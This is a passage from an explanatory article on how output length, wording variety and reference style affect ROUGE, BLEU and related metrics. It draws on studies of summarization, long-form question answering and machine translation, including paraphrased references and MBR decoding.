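The curve is fairly flat near its peak, which helps explain the similar scores of GSum and GLOBAL in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. GSum's summaries average 77.6 words and GLOBAL's 55.5, but their ROUGE-1 F1 scores are 45.5 and 45.2 out of 100. GSum's extra 22 words matched the references at almost exactly the rate needed to leave F1 unchanged.

Those words did include facts from the reference summaries, however. The researchers broke the reference summaries of 500 articles into short single facts, such as who did what, and paid workers to check which of them each system's summary included. GSum's summaries included 44.5% of the facts and GLOBAL's 36.4%. The two systems had nearly the same F1 because GSum's lower precision offset its higher coverage, so a team that switched from GLOBAL to GSum and looked only at F1 would miss the difference of eight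 percentage points.

### Long answers to questions

When references are longer, scores can peak at much longer outputs. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) uses questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why almost all boats are white. Each question has an average of about 12 references, which are paragraph-length answers by forum users. The system's answer gets its score from the reference it matches best.

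The researchers' own system wrote answers averaging 187 tokens (words or pieces of words). To measure the effect of length, they recomputed ROUGE-L using only the first part of each answer. Cutting an answer also removes information, so they then repeated each shortened answer until it was as long as the original, without adding any information.

| Part of the answer kept | Average tokens kept | ROUGE-L × 100, shortened | ROUGE-L × 100, repeated to full length |
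|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 50% | 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 80% | 149 | 24.2 | 24.3 |
| 100% | 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

ROUGE-L rose all the way to the full length of 187 tokens, so any peak lies beyond that. Going from 18 to 37 tokens added 3.4 points, but the last 38 tokens added only 0.2.

Repetition recovered only 0.8 of the 7 points that the shortest version had lost. Repeating a text can slightly lengthen the shared sequence that ROUGE-L counts, because a later copy may have a matching word in the right place, but repetition adds no new words. The longer answers scored higher mainly because they contained new words that matched the reference.

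Matching words aren't necessarily informative, though. Krishna and colleagues also submitted five copies of each question as its answer. These answers scored 20.0 on the validation questions, while BART + DPR, a system that looks up documents and writes an answer from them, scored 18.5. Questions and answers on the same subject share names and common words, and five copies make the answer long enough to raise the score.

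Length may also partly explain why Krishna and colleagues' system ranked first on the public leaderboard. It scored 23.2 on the test questions, against 20.6 for BART, a neural model that answers without looking anything up. The researchers didn't have BART's leaderboard answers, but a similar BART model in a public demonstration wrote only 59 words on average. In the table's experiment, cutting their own system's answers to about 56 tokens lowered its score by 2.2 points, most of the gap between the two systems. The comparison is rough because the question sets and the versions of BART differ.

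Whether a longer output scores lower therefore depends on how long the reference is and how well the added words match it. If a system's answers grow from 50 words to 100, the highest possible ROUGE-1 F1 falls from 0.57 to 0.33 against a 20-word reference but rises from 0.50 to 0.80 against a 150-word reference. The added words still have to match the longer reference to raise the score, while against the shorter one even perfect content scores low.

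### Language models and short references

Modern language models often write summaries much longer than the references. The BBC's reference summaries average about 21 words, and journalists wrote them partly to draw readers into the article. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, asked four language models from 2023 and 2024 to summarize BBC articles in one or two sentences. All four averaged at least 39 words. The recall figures in the table are estimates from the average lengths and F1 scores.

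| Model | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.0 | 0.267 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.5 | 0.255 | 0.45 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.5 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Falcon-40B | 66.0 | 0.242 | 0.51 |

F1 falls steadily as the summaries get longer, even though the longer ones appear to contain more of the reference. For one article, the BBC's summary says only that Sherwood Forest could get a £13m Robin Hood attraction under new plans. Llama3-8B's summary included a visitor centre, a medieval-style castle and up to 100 new jobs. These details all lower precision, even if they are useful.

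Gilhuly and Shahzad compared different models, so length isn't the only thing that varies. The three older methods they tested produced 45 to 52 words and scored much lower, between 0.133 and 0.216. A content filter also blocked GPT-3.5-Turbo from processing 388 of the 6,370 articles. With only four language models, the neat ordering could be partly due to chance.

Janakiraman and Ghoraani (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization*, asked each of 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for summaries of 50, 100 and 150 tokens. Average ROUGE-1 F1 was 0.241, 0.250 and 0.249, so tripling the length hardly changed it. But these averages combine seven collections, with only 30 documents from each. Some collections have one-sentence references and others have scientific abstracts or summaries of bills, so a fall on the short references could easily cancel a rise on the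 long ones.

The flat scores don't show that ROUGE missed an improvement either. Other language models rated the summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 4.28 at 50 tokens to 4.51 at 150. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) warns that such judges can be biased towards longer texts. Meanwhile, an automatic measure of the summaries' agreement with their sources dropped from 0.486 to 0.281. The longer summaries may have been more complete, less accurate or both.

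The largest falls occur in image captioning, where the references are often a single short sentence. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports results on COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs. InstructBLIP, whose captions were about as long as the references, scored 142.2 on CIDEr, an overlap score that gives more weight to rarer phrases. LLaVA-1.5, whose descriptions were much longer, scored 0.3. This does not mean that InstructBLIP's captions were hundreds of times better. The usual version of CIDEr explicitly penalizes differences in length, so length affects it more than ROUGE, but the researchers found that BLEU and similar scores also dropped sharply as captions grew.

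Those two captioning models differed in more than length. *Evaluating Remote Sensing Image Captions Beyond Metric Biases* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment with aerial photographs. The researchers had a language model extract ten simple facts from the human captions, for example that cars are parked in parking lots, and then write captions of three different lengths from those same ten facts. Reference-based scores fell sharply for the longer captions.

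This is good evidence that length itself can lower the scores of text written by a current kind of model, but weaker evidence that the scores were wrong. When a caption gets longer without adding facts, the extra words are mostly padding, and many readers would prefer the short version. A fairer test of the scores would add true, useful facts that the references leave out.

Some researchers now avoid the problem by fixing the length again. *Blind to the Human Touch* uses only articles whose human summaries had 95 to 105 words, which left just 286 from the CNN and Daily Mail collection. The researchers then asked language models to write 100-word summaries. Scores are easier to compare at equal length, but they don't measure how well a system performs when its output length isn't fixed.

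## Why does more varied wording lower the scores?

Suppose human translators render a certain foreign word as "begin" 70% of the time and as "start" 30% of the time, and both are equally correct. A system that always writes "begin" will match a single reference 70% of the time. A system that varies its choice exactly as the translators do will match less often:

> 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A human translator scored against a colleague's reference would also match 58% of the time. The repetitive system scores higher than the human even though it has no extra information, which is one reason human translations sometimes score below machine output.

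The loss grows quickly with phrase length. Over four independent choices of this kind, the repetitive system matches all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴) and the varied one 11% of the time (0.58⁴). Varied wording therefore reduces single-word matches by about a sixth and four-word matches by more than half.

Writers don't have a free choice at every word. Suppose instead that every fourth word is a choice between two synonyms, such as "begin" and "start", and that all the other words match the reference. Every run of four words then contains exactly one choice.

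| Score | Always the commoner word | Varied as people vary |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, single words | 0.925 | 0.895 |
| Precision, two-word runs | 0.850 | 0.790 |
| Precision, three-word runs | 0.775 | 0.685 |
| Precision, four-word runs | 0.700 | 0.580 |
| BLEU | 0.81 | 0.73 |

When the output and reference are the same length, ROUGE-1 F1 equals single-word precision, so it drops by only 3%. BLEU drops by 10% because one unexpected word can prevent up to four overlapping four-word sequences from matching the reference.

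Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, ran an experiment very similar to this example. They picked ten words in the training data of a translation system and replaced each occurrence with one of two substitutes, at a rate they controlled. After training the system, they generated translations by sampling and by beam search. Sampling draws each next word at random according to the probabilities the system has learned. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial translations at every step and outputs the most probable complete one. Sampling closely reproduced the rates in the training data, while beam search overused the more common substitute whenever the rates were uneven. The system had therefore learned how often people use each word, but beam search discarded most of that variation.

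### Why a fixed output can always match the best score

The example generalises to any set of possible outputs. For a given input, let Q(y) be the probability that the system produces output y. Let S(y) be the score y would get on average over all the references that people might write. Then

> expected score = sum over all y of Q(y) × S(y)

This is an average of the S(y) values weighted by the probabilities Q(y), so it can't exceed the largest S(y). A system that always produces the output with the highest S(y) reaches that maximum. A varied system can tie with it only if all its outputs share that highest value.

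More varied wording can sometimes raise the score. A system that always wrote "start" would match 30% of the time, and varying its choice would raise that to 58%. But always writing "begin" would raise it further. Most developers already have their systems generate the most likely wording, so extra variety usually lowers the score.

The argument assumes that, for a given input, the system's random choices carry no information about which words the reference uses. This assumption can fail if the person who wrote the reference started from the system's own output. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, worked with four sets of Czech references, one of which consisted largely of corrected output from a competing system. If that system had produced the rarer word, the reference would probably have kept it.

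The argument also depends on the test-set score being the average of the scores for individual texts, which is usually true of ROUGE but not of BLEU. The conclusion still holds for BLEU if we treat the complete list of outputs as one long output, because some fixed list then has the highest expected score. It also holds with several references. It fails if the evaluator collects several outputs per input and keeps only the best score, because a system that offered both "begin" and "start" would then match every time.

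The fixed output that scores best doesn't have to be a good text. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, searched the training captions for the one sentence that would score best as the output for an entire test set. On a collection of short videos with up to 41 reference captions each, "A man is playing" got a BLEU of 30.6 out of 100, while a leading captioning system got 47.9. No developer would get this result by accident, because it took a deliberate search against the test set. On a collection of photographs with five captions each, the best single sentence, about a pizza on a table, scored only 9.1, against 34.4 for a real system.

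Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, define a translation system's accuracy as the same kind of average, over inputs, references and the system's possible outputs. They call a system perfectly natural if no observer could reliably distinguish its translations, taken together, from ordinary texts in the target language. Naturalness is therefore a property of the whole collection. A thousand translations that use "begin" and never "start" would look odd, even if each one is fine on its own. They prove that the best accuracy a system can reach never rises, and in practice almost always falls, as the required naturalness increases. A mediocre system can still improve on both at once, because the conflict appears only near the limit, where a system can gain accuracy only by becoming less natural.

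### Searching for the likeliest translation

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured how much variety is lost when translation systems use search instead of sampling. A fully trained system scored 14 BLEU points higher with search than with sampling. Using search, a system trained for only a third of one pass through its data matched the fully trained system's sampled score of 16.2.

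They then compared fully trained systems' English–German translations with human ones. Word frequencies in sampled translations differed from those in human translations about as much as two portions of the human translations differed from each other, while translations produced by search differed more. A simple classifier using only word frequencies distinguished search translations from human ones with more than 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but it couldn't distinguish sampled translations from human ones. A neural classifier was somewhat more accurate on both, and it was also more accurate on search translations than on sampled ones.

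Some of the lost variety matters to readers. In the German–English comparison at a BLEU of 16.2, the sampled translations used "she" in 35% of the places where it belonged, compared with 4% for the searched ones. Search often replaced "she" with "he", which was more common in the training data. The searched system had far less training, so search may not explain the whole gap. But even in the fully trained systems, search favoured whichever gender was more common in the data.

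Human-like variation explains only part of the 14-point drop, because sampling also produces more bad translations. Ott and colleagues had ten translators each translate the same 500 sentences. When they scored one human translation against another, the average BLEU was 44.5 for French and 32.1 for German. If their system had varied as people do, two of its sampled translations should have scored about the same against each other, but they scored only 28.6 for French and 24.2 for German. The system spread its probability over too many sentences, including poor ones. For French, they also generated 200 translations per sentence by search and 200 by sampling, and scored each against the closest of the ten human versions. The searched translations averaged 56.4 and the sampled ones 39.1. However, the sampled translations came close to more of the human versions, an average of 7.4 of the ten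 compared with 5.0 for the searched ones. Roberts and colleagues had no human ratings, so it is unclear from their work how many of the 14 points came from harmless variation and how many from errors.

Their one firm conclusion is that "human-level BLEU" is a misleading benchmark, because a system can reach it by producing less varied translations than any group of human translators would.

### Output diversity, vocabulary and style

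The linearity argument is about output diversity, which you can't see in a single translation. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues more broadly that diversity may not even be a property of a single text, since much of the variety in human language comes from differences between speakers and changes over time.

Self-BLEU, the usual measure of output diversity, can also miss differences in diversity. *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation* (2019) gives the example of a sentence with two valid translations. One system produces the first translation four times, and another produces each translation twice. Every output is identical to at least one of the other three, so self-BLEU is 100 for both systems. Comparing the outputs in pairs reveals the difference, because some of the second system's pairs don't match.

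The linearity argument doesn't cover lexical diversity. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared English and Czech texts written by language models with human texts, counting the different words in each stretch of 100 words. The models wrote at two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. With one exception, vocabulary was at least as varied at the higher temperature. But several models, notably some of Anthropic's, came close to the human level even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the likeliest next word and output diversity nearly disappears.

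A richer vocabulary lowers BLEU only if the new words are less likely to be in the reference than the words they replace. They often are, because synonyms that people rarely use are also rare in references. Even when a rare word matches the reference, it adds very little to the score. Caglayan and colleagues scored one set of human captions against four others, then replaced every word that occurred fewer than 30 times in the training captions with a meaningless placeholder. BLEU fell from 19.96 to 19.80, whereas replacing just the word "a" lowered it to 9.20.

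Output can also score lower because its style differs from the reference's. A system that translates a sentence the same way every time, in ordinary words, may still lose points because it starts with a different clause. We can't predict the size of this loss from the linearity argument, so we have to measure it by experiment.

### The rewording test

In *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording directly because their own system for translating novels had scored poorly on BLEU. They had GPT-4o translate a set of Chinese sentences into English, then reword both its translations and the human reference with entirely different vocabulary but the same meaning. They scored the versions with BLEU and CometKiwi, a neural metric that compares a translation with the original sentence and needs no reference.

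| English text | BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 100.0 | 82.7 |
| Human reference, reworded | 12.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o translation | 29.4 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o translation, reworded | 11.5 | 82.8 |

Rewording lowered the BLEU score of the GPT-4o translations by about three-fifths. The reworded reference scored less than half as high as GPT-4o's original translation, even though the reference would have received a perfect score before it was reworded.

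How convincing this is depends on whether the rewording preserved the meaning, which no human raters checked in this test. For the human reference, CometKiwi didn't change, which is fairly good evidence that it did. For the GPT-4o translations, CometKiwi dropped by 2.1 points. That is much smaller than the fall in BLEU, but larger than GPT-4o's lead over the older GPT-4 Turbo in another test by Wu and colleagues, which was 1.2 points on English–Chinese and 1.9 on English–German. So the reworded translations may have been slightly worse, perhaps because replacing every possible word made some sentences awkward. Still, a modest loss of quality can't account for most of an 18-point fall in BLEU when the reworded reference lost 87.5 points with no measured loss of quality.

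### What more references can do

The obvious remedy is to collect more references, which BLEU was designed to use. If four translators work independently, the chance that at least one writes "start" is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, compared with 30% for one translator. The table applies the same calculation to the two systems introduced earlier. The last two columns show the chance of matching a run of four such choices, which counts only if a single reference contains the whole run.

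| Number of references | One word, always "begin" | One word, varied | Four-word run, always the commoner words | Four-word run, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 24% | 11% |
| 4 | 99% | 92% | 67% | 35% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 99% | 94% | 61% |

With four references instead of one, the varied system's match rate for single words rises from 83% to 93% of the repetitive system's, which removes most of its disadvantage. For four-word runs, it rises only from 47% to 53%, because four choices between two words make 16 possible combinations and a few references can't cover the rarer ones. Adding references therefore raises both systems' BLEU scores considerably but does much less to make the comparison fair.

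In practice, BLEU scores rise a lot when more references are added. Ott and colleagues had 500 sentences translated into French ten times each. The output their system produced by search scored 41.6 against the single original reference and 81.5 against the ten new ones. But BLEU becomes a better measure only if the added references make it agree more closely with human judgement, and a higher score doesn't show that.

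### References in a different style

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that the style of the references mattered more than their number. Human translators often follow the word order and sentence structure of the original, which produces translationese, a style that reads less naturally than text first written in the target language. If all the references share this style, a system that writes more natural sentences will lose matches however many references there are.

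Researchers asked linguists to paraphrase the German references for a 2019 translation competition. A first attempt on 100 sentences produced only minor changes, so the researchers told the linguists to change each sentence as much as possible without changing its meaning. They also commissioned an additional ordinary translation. The seven systems that people had rated highest had BLEU scores of 42 to 46 against the original reference and 13 to 15 against its paraphrase.

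Although scores were lower with the paraphrased reference, they matched human ratings better. Across all 22 systems, the rank correlation between BLEU and human ratings rose from 0.72 to 0.79, and on the previous year's competition it rose from 0.75 to 0.91. Facebook's system, which people had rated best in 2019, ranked sixth of the top seven on ordinary BLEU and first with the paraphrased reference.

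The matching phrases help explain this. The four-word sequences in Facebook's output that most often matched the original reference (counting punctuation marks as words) were stock phrases like ", sagte er ." ("he said"), which matched 28 times. The most frequent matches with the paraphrases were details such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the magnitude of an earthquake. These details are much harder to reword, so matching them is a better sign that the translation has the right content.

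Freitag and colleagues also scored three versions of a system that differed in how natural their output was. The first was trained only on texts paired with their translations. The second added a model that rewrites the output to make it more natural. The third used back-translation, which adds ordinary German texts and their machine translations into English to the training data.

| System | Human rating out of 100 | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
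|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

The basic version scored highest against the original reference, although people liked it least, so a team that relied on BLEU would have rejected both improvements. Scoring against the paraphrased reference ranked the three versions in the order people preferred. But the gaps were only 0.2 points, so this is stronger evidence that the original reference was biased than that BLEU with a paraphrased reference can reliably distinguish similar systems.

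Using more references at once did not help. When BLEU used both ordinary translations as references, its correlation was 0.75. Adding both paraphrases left it at 0.75, below the 0.79 for the single best paraphrase. Most phrases that match a paraphrase also match an ordinary translation, so adding paraphrases hardly changes the number of matches, and the score still depends mostly on the ordinary references, which contain many stock phrases.

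### Automatic paraphrases

Paying linguists to rewrite every reference is expensive. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used neural models instead, for translations from several languages into English. Adding five sampled paraphrases per sentence raised the average BLEU from 29.8 to 40.1. But the average correlation with human ratings of whole systems rose by only 0.024, while the best metrics in that year's competition had correlations 0.079 higher than ordinary BLEU's.

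More varied paraphrases generally helped more. Among the methods that did not use the competing systems' output, sampled paraphrases helped most, even though raters found them the least faithful to the original meaning. But in a smaller test on 500 sentences, even human paraphrases written to be as different as possible brought only limited gains.

Bawden and colleagues tested whether adding paraphrases as extra references helps BLEU rank two translations of the same sentence. Automatic paraphrases corrected the ranking in up to 9.6% of comparisons, but reversed a correct ranking almost as often. Human paraphrases corrected it in 8.3% and reversed a correct one in 6.5%. An extra reference adds phrases that a good translation might use, but bad translations contain some of those phrases too, so their scores can also rise.

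A later study, *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), got better results with a stronger language model. It used GPT-3.5 to rewrite each reference in ten ways, with a separate instruction for each, such as changing the sentence structure or the level of formality. BLEU matched professional raters' judgments of which of two systems was better in 71.5% of cases with the single original reference, and in 77.7% with the ten rewrites added. For individual Chinese–English sentences, its correlation with the raters' judgments rose from 0.145 to 0.194. The two studies measured agreement differently, so their gains aren't directly comparable, but this one is large enough to matter to a developer.

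The stronger model explains only part of the improvement. In the same test, older paraphrasing models brought the sentence-level correlation to between 0.174 and 0.182. Simply asking GPT-3.5 to paraphrase gave 0.176, so the varied instructions also seem to have mattered. Even with eleven references, BLEU did worse than COMET, a neural metric, did with one. COMET agreed with the raters on 82.8% of system pairs and had a sentence-level correlation of 0.356.

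It isn't settled how free the wording of a good reference should be. Zouhar and Bojar compared references for English–Czech news translation from ordinary agencies, a high-quality agency, and translation scholars who had restructured many sentences to avoid translationese. The high-quality agency's references worked best, with an average sentence-level correlation of 0.154 across six metrics, against 0.147 for the scholars' much more expensive ones. The difference is small and concerns single sentences, whereas Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems. Zouhar and Bojar attribute the result to the 2020 systems they tested, which still produced translationese and so had little in common with the scholars' sentences. They expect the freer references to work better for language models that produce more natural text. They also found that adding references helped up to about seven per sentence,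 with negligible gains after that.

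## When have scores fallen while people judged the text better?

The rewording test showed that BLEU can fall sharply without any measured loss of quality. To show that a real system can improve while its score falls, researchers need people to judge two outputs for each input. An English–German translation experiment comes closest to this. A study of news summaries also found a clear conflict between scores and readers' votes, but the systems it compared differed in several ways at once.

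### Translations chosen by a neural metric

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, kept the same translation system but replaced beam search, the usual search for the most probable translation, with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. For each English sentence they sampled 1,000 German translations. They scored every candidate against all 1,000, using the candidates in place of human references, and kept the one with the highest average:

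> average score of candidate h = (1/1,000) × sum over all candidates y of u(h, y)

Here u(h, y) is the score that h gets when y serves as the reference. If u is BLEU, the method picks the candidate that shares the most phrases with the others. If u is BLEURT, a network trained on human ratings, it picks the candidate with the highest average predicted rating. Scoring 1,000 candidates takes a million comparisons per sentence, but eight random candidates were enough to beat beam search on BLEURT.

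Four professional translators then marked the errors in each version. A major error counted 5 points, a minor error 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1. The MQM score is the average number of points per sentence. The log probability in the table is based on the probability the system assigned to the translation, so a lower number means less likely wording. The YiSi metric matches words by their embeddings, and chrF matches short runs of characters instead of words.

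| English–German translation | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Log probability | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translator | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.388 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | −13.2 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | −11.4 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.571 |
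| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.661 |

With BLEURT v0.2, BLEU fell by about a quarter compared with beam search, while MQM error points fell by 18%. With BLEURT v0.1, BLEU fell by 15% and error points by 23%. Both reductions in error points were statistically significant. The human translator scored 2.8 BLEU points lower than beam search but had less than a fifth as many error points.

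The drop in errors was mostly in word choice. Using BLEURT v0.2 instead of beam search reduced major errors in which a term did not suit its context from 151 to 98. Major mistranslations fell from 70 to 58, awkward phrasings from 66 to 46, and omissions from 18 to 7.

### Why the better translations shared fewer phrases

In one of the paper's examples, from German into English, the system gave a wrong translation a higher probability than two human ones. The German sentence describes an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", an idiom for something people could see coming. Beam search translated this literally as "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", with a log probability of −2.8. One human translator wrote that the outbreak occurred "predictably" and another that it happened "on cue". Both versions had log probabilities of about −18.

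Choosing candidates by overlap keeps the output close to the most likely wording, for the same reason that always writing "begin" and never "start" raises BLEU. BLEURT doesn't count shared phrases, so a less common phrase that fits well can be chosen. The translations chosen by BLEURT v0.2 had a log probability about 13 lower than those from beam search. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical translation was roughly 400,000 times less likely.

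Freitag and colleagues also used BLEU to measure how similar the versions were to one another. The beam search output scored 77.0 against the version chosen by BLEU, but 39.8 against the version chosen by BLEURT v0.2. Two human translations of the same text scored about 31 against each other. The BLEURT v0.2 version scored about 25 against either of them, so it shared fewer phrases with each human translation than the two shared with each other.

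Ordinary variation between good translators could therefore explain a fall from 34 to about 31, but not the whole fall to 25. The rest may come from remaining errors, or from unusual phrasing that BLEURT scores highly. BLEURT v0.1 produced slightly fewer error points with a BLEU of 29.2, so the improvement didn't require a fall to 25. The published tables don't include output lengths, so it is unclear whether the translations became longer or shorter.

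BLEURT scores were unreliable for translations that had been selected using BLEURT. BLEURT v0.2 scored the translations selected with v0.2 above those selected with v0.1, but the professional translators found slightly more errors in the v0.2 set. The difference in MQM is small, and the paper doesn't report a significance test for it. BLEURT v0.2 failed more clearly by scoring both sets above the human translation, which had about a quarter of their error points. A high score on a metric is weak evidence of quality when the same metric was used to select the text.

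BLEU also barely changed in a case where quality may have fallen. The version chosen using YiSi had almost the same BLEU score as beam search, but 20% more error points.

### Two limits on the translation result

From German to English, BLEU fell from 33.1 with beam search to 28.2 with BLEURT v0.1 and 28.4 with v0.2. MQM improved from 0.345 to 0.302 and 0.272, but the paper marks neither gain as significant. There was little left to improve, since 0.345 is about one minor error in every three sentences. The human translation used for comparison had a lower BLEU score than beam search, at 29.5, and more error points than any machine version, at 0.447. Freitag and colleagues checked the ratings and confirmed that the human translation contained critical errors, so in this case the text with the lower BLEU score was worse.

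The more serious limit comes from a smaller system with 93 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), compared with 375 million in the main experiment. Three professional translators rated English–German output from both systems on a scale from 0 to 6.

| System and method | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| Large, MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 4.67 |
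| Small, beam search | 32.2 | 69.7 | 4.31 |
| Small, MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 21.8 | 70.5 | 3.55 |

The change of method lowered BLEU by 8.9 points for the large system and 10.4 for the small one, but the translators rated the large system's new output higher and the small system's much lower. BLEURT rose for both systems, though by only 0.8 points for the small one. Each metric moved in the same direction for both systems, so a developer could not have used direction alone to tell which system had improved.

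The small system failed because its samples were worse, both as candidates and as substitutes for references. Freitag and colleagues tested the two roles separately by taking candidates from one system and references from the other. Candidates from the large system with references from the small one gave a BLEURT score of 76.2, while the reverse gave 73.0, so poor candidates lowered the score more than poor references did.

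Quality fell even more clearly when the researchers instead used two versions of COMET-QE, a metric that needs no reference, to pick the best of the large system's 1,000 candidates. BLEU dropped to 20.1 with one version and 15.2 with the other, and the human ratings dropped to 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source sentence. MBR decoding offers some protection against this, because an unrelated translation differs from most of the other candidates and gets a low average score.

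### News summaries by GPT-3

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three summarizers. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, received only an instruction to summarize the article in a given number of sentences. BRIO was trained on thousands of articles and their reference summaries, and held the best published scores on two standard datasets. T0 was trained to follow instructions for many tasks, including summarizing articles from these datasets.

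For the human judgements, the researchers collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles published in 2022, after the standard collections. This avoided testing GPT-3 on articles that might have been in its training data. Three readers saw all three summaries of each article and picked the best and worst, with ties allowed. They received no definition of quality and judged which summary they would want to see when browsing the web.

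The automatic scores come from different articles, 500 from the test set of each older collection. The table shows both kinds of result. The percentages are majority votes, and both scores are out of 100.

| News site | System | Voted best | Voted worst | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 31.9 | 3.8 |
| CNN | BRIO | 36% | 24% | 38.5 | 6.6 |
| CNN | T0 | 8% | 67% | 35.1 | 5.9 |
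| BBC | GPT-3 | 57% | 15% | 28.8 | 2.2 |
| BBC | BRIO | 20% | 56% | 49.7 | 10.6 |
| BBC | T0 | 30% | 29% | 44.2 | 8.0 |

Readers preferred GPT-3's summaries for both news sites, and its lead over the next best system was statistically significant. Yet it had the lowest ROUGE-1 and BLEU scores on both. For CNN, T0 scored higher than GPT-3, even though readers voted T0's summaries the worst for two-thirds of the articles. GPT-3 also scored lower than earlier studies had reported for copying an article's first three sentences.

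These gaps are too large to dismiss as noise. Researchers knew that small differences in ROUGE were unreliable, but earlier work suggested that differences of five points or more usually reflected people's preferences. On the CNN articles, BRIO's ROUGE-L was 6.7 points higher than GPT-3's, but readers preferred GPT-3.

The votes and scores came from different articles, and GPT-3 might have done relatively better on the 2022 articles used for the votes. For CNN, this seems unlikely to reverse the result, because the systems and the type of article were the same. The BBC comparison is weaker because its older collection uses the first sentence of each story as the reference and removes it from the article. The systems were therefore scored on summaries of incomplete articles, while readers judged summaries of complete ones.

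The readers also disagreed considerably. The three readers unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one reader chose BRIO for more than 60% of the CNN articles. Many readers would evidently have been happy with BRIO's style, even though the majority was not.

### Length, wording and house style

On the CNN articles, GPT-3's sentences averaged 23.4 words, compared with 15.8 for BRIO and 14.9 for T0. BRIO's summaries had more sentences, so their total length was closer to GPT-3's, at about 58 words compared with 68. T0's summaries averaged only about 40 words, and readers who voted them the worst often cited their shortness.

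GPT-3's extra length could explain roughly half of its 6.6-point ROUGE gap with BRIO on the CNN articles, and the rest comes from having fewer matching words. The CNN references average about 46 words. If we treat the average scores as the F1 scores of single texts, BRIO's 58 words contained about 20 matches and GPT-3's 68 words about 18. With 20 matches, GPT-3 would have scored about 35.3 instead of 31.9. For the BBC articles, where GPT-3 wrote sentences of about 28 words and BRIO of about 20, the same calculation attributes about a third of the gap to length. These estimates are rough because they combine lengths from the 2022 articles with scores from the older ones.

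Differences in length explain little of the variation in the votes, although people often favour longer texts. In an appendix to their paper, Goyal and colleagues compared, for each article, how much longer GPT-3's summary was than its closest rival's and how many more votes it got. The correlation was 0.17 for CNN, which means that length accounts for only about 3% of the variation, and 0.02 for BBC. Their impression was that GPT-3's summaries were slightly wordier than BRIO's but easier to read, and contained about as much information.

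This is good evidence that readers were not just picking the longest summary, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length. The correlation measures whether a bigger difference in length brought more votes. If readers found BRIO's short sentences choppy, GPT-3 could have gained votes on most articles without gaining more where the difference was greatest. Asking GPT-3 for summaries of the same length as BRIO's would have been a stronger test.

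Novel wording doesn't seem to explain why GPT-3's scores were furthest behind on the BBC articles, because its summaries of them used fewer new words than its rivals' did. Goyal and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a summary's words that don't occur in the article. For BBC, GPT-3's share was 16.4%, compared with 24.6% for BRIO and 26.3% for T0. For CNN, GPT-3's share was 16.3%, compared with 12.1% for BRIO and 16.4% for T0.

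This happened because BRIO had learned to write sentences like the BBC references. More than a third of the words in those references don't occur in the rest of the article, because each reference is the opening sentence of a news story, which often contains facts that the story doesn't repeat. BRIO's sentences often included details with no basis in the text. Readers who voted its BBC summaries the worst often mentioned misleading or incorrect information. The researchers had even replaced BRIO's most obvious failures, which affected about 30% of the articles, before showing the summaries to readers.

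Imitating a collection's references therefore seems to matter more for ROUGE than novelty does. A fourth collection, Newsroom, tests this because T0 had not been trained on its references. T0's ROUGE-1 was 3 to 15 points higher than GPT-3's on the other three collections, but on Newsroom T0 scored 25.6 and GPT-3 scored 27.4. PEGASUS, which was trained on Newsroom, scored 39.2. Readers did not vote on the Newsroom summaries, so this result explains the scores but doesn't show whether readers would have agreed with them.

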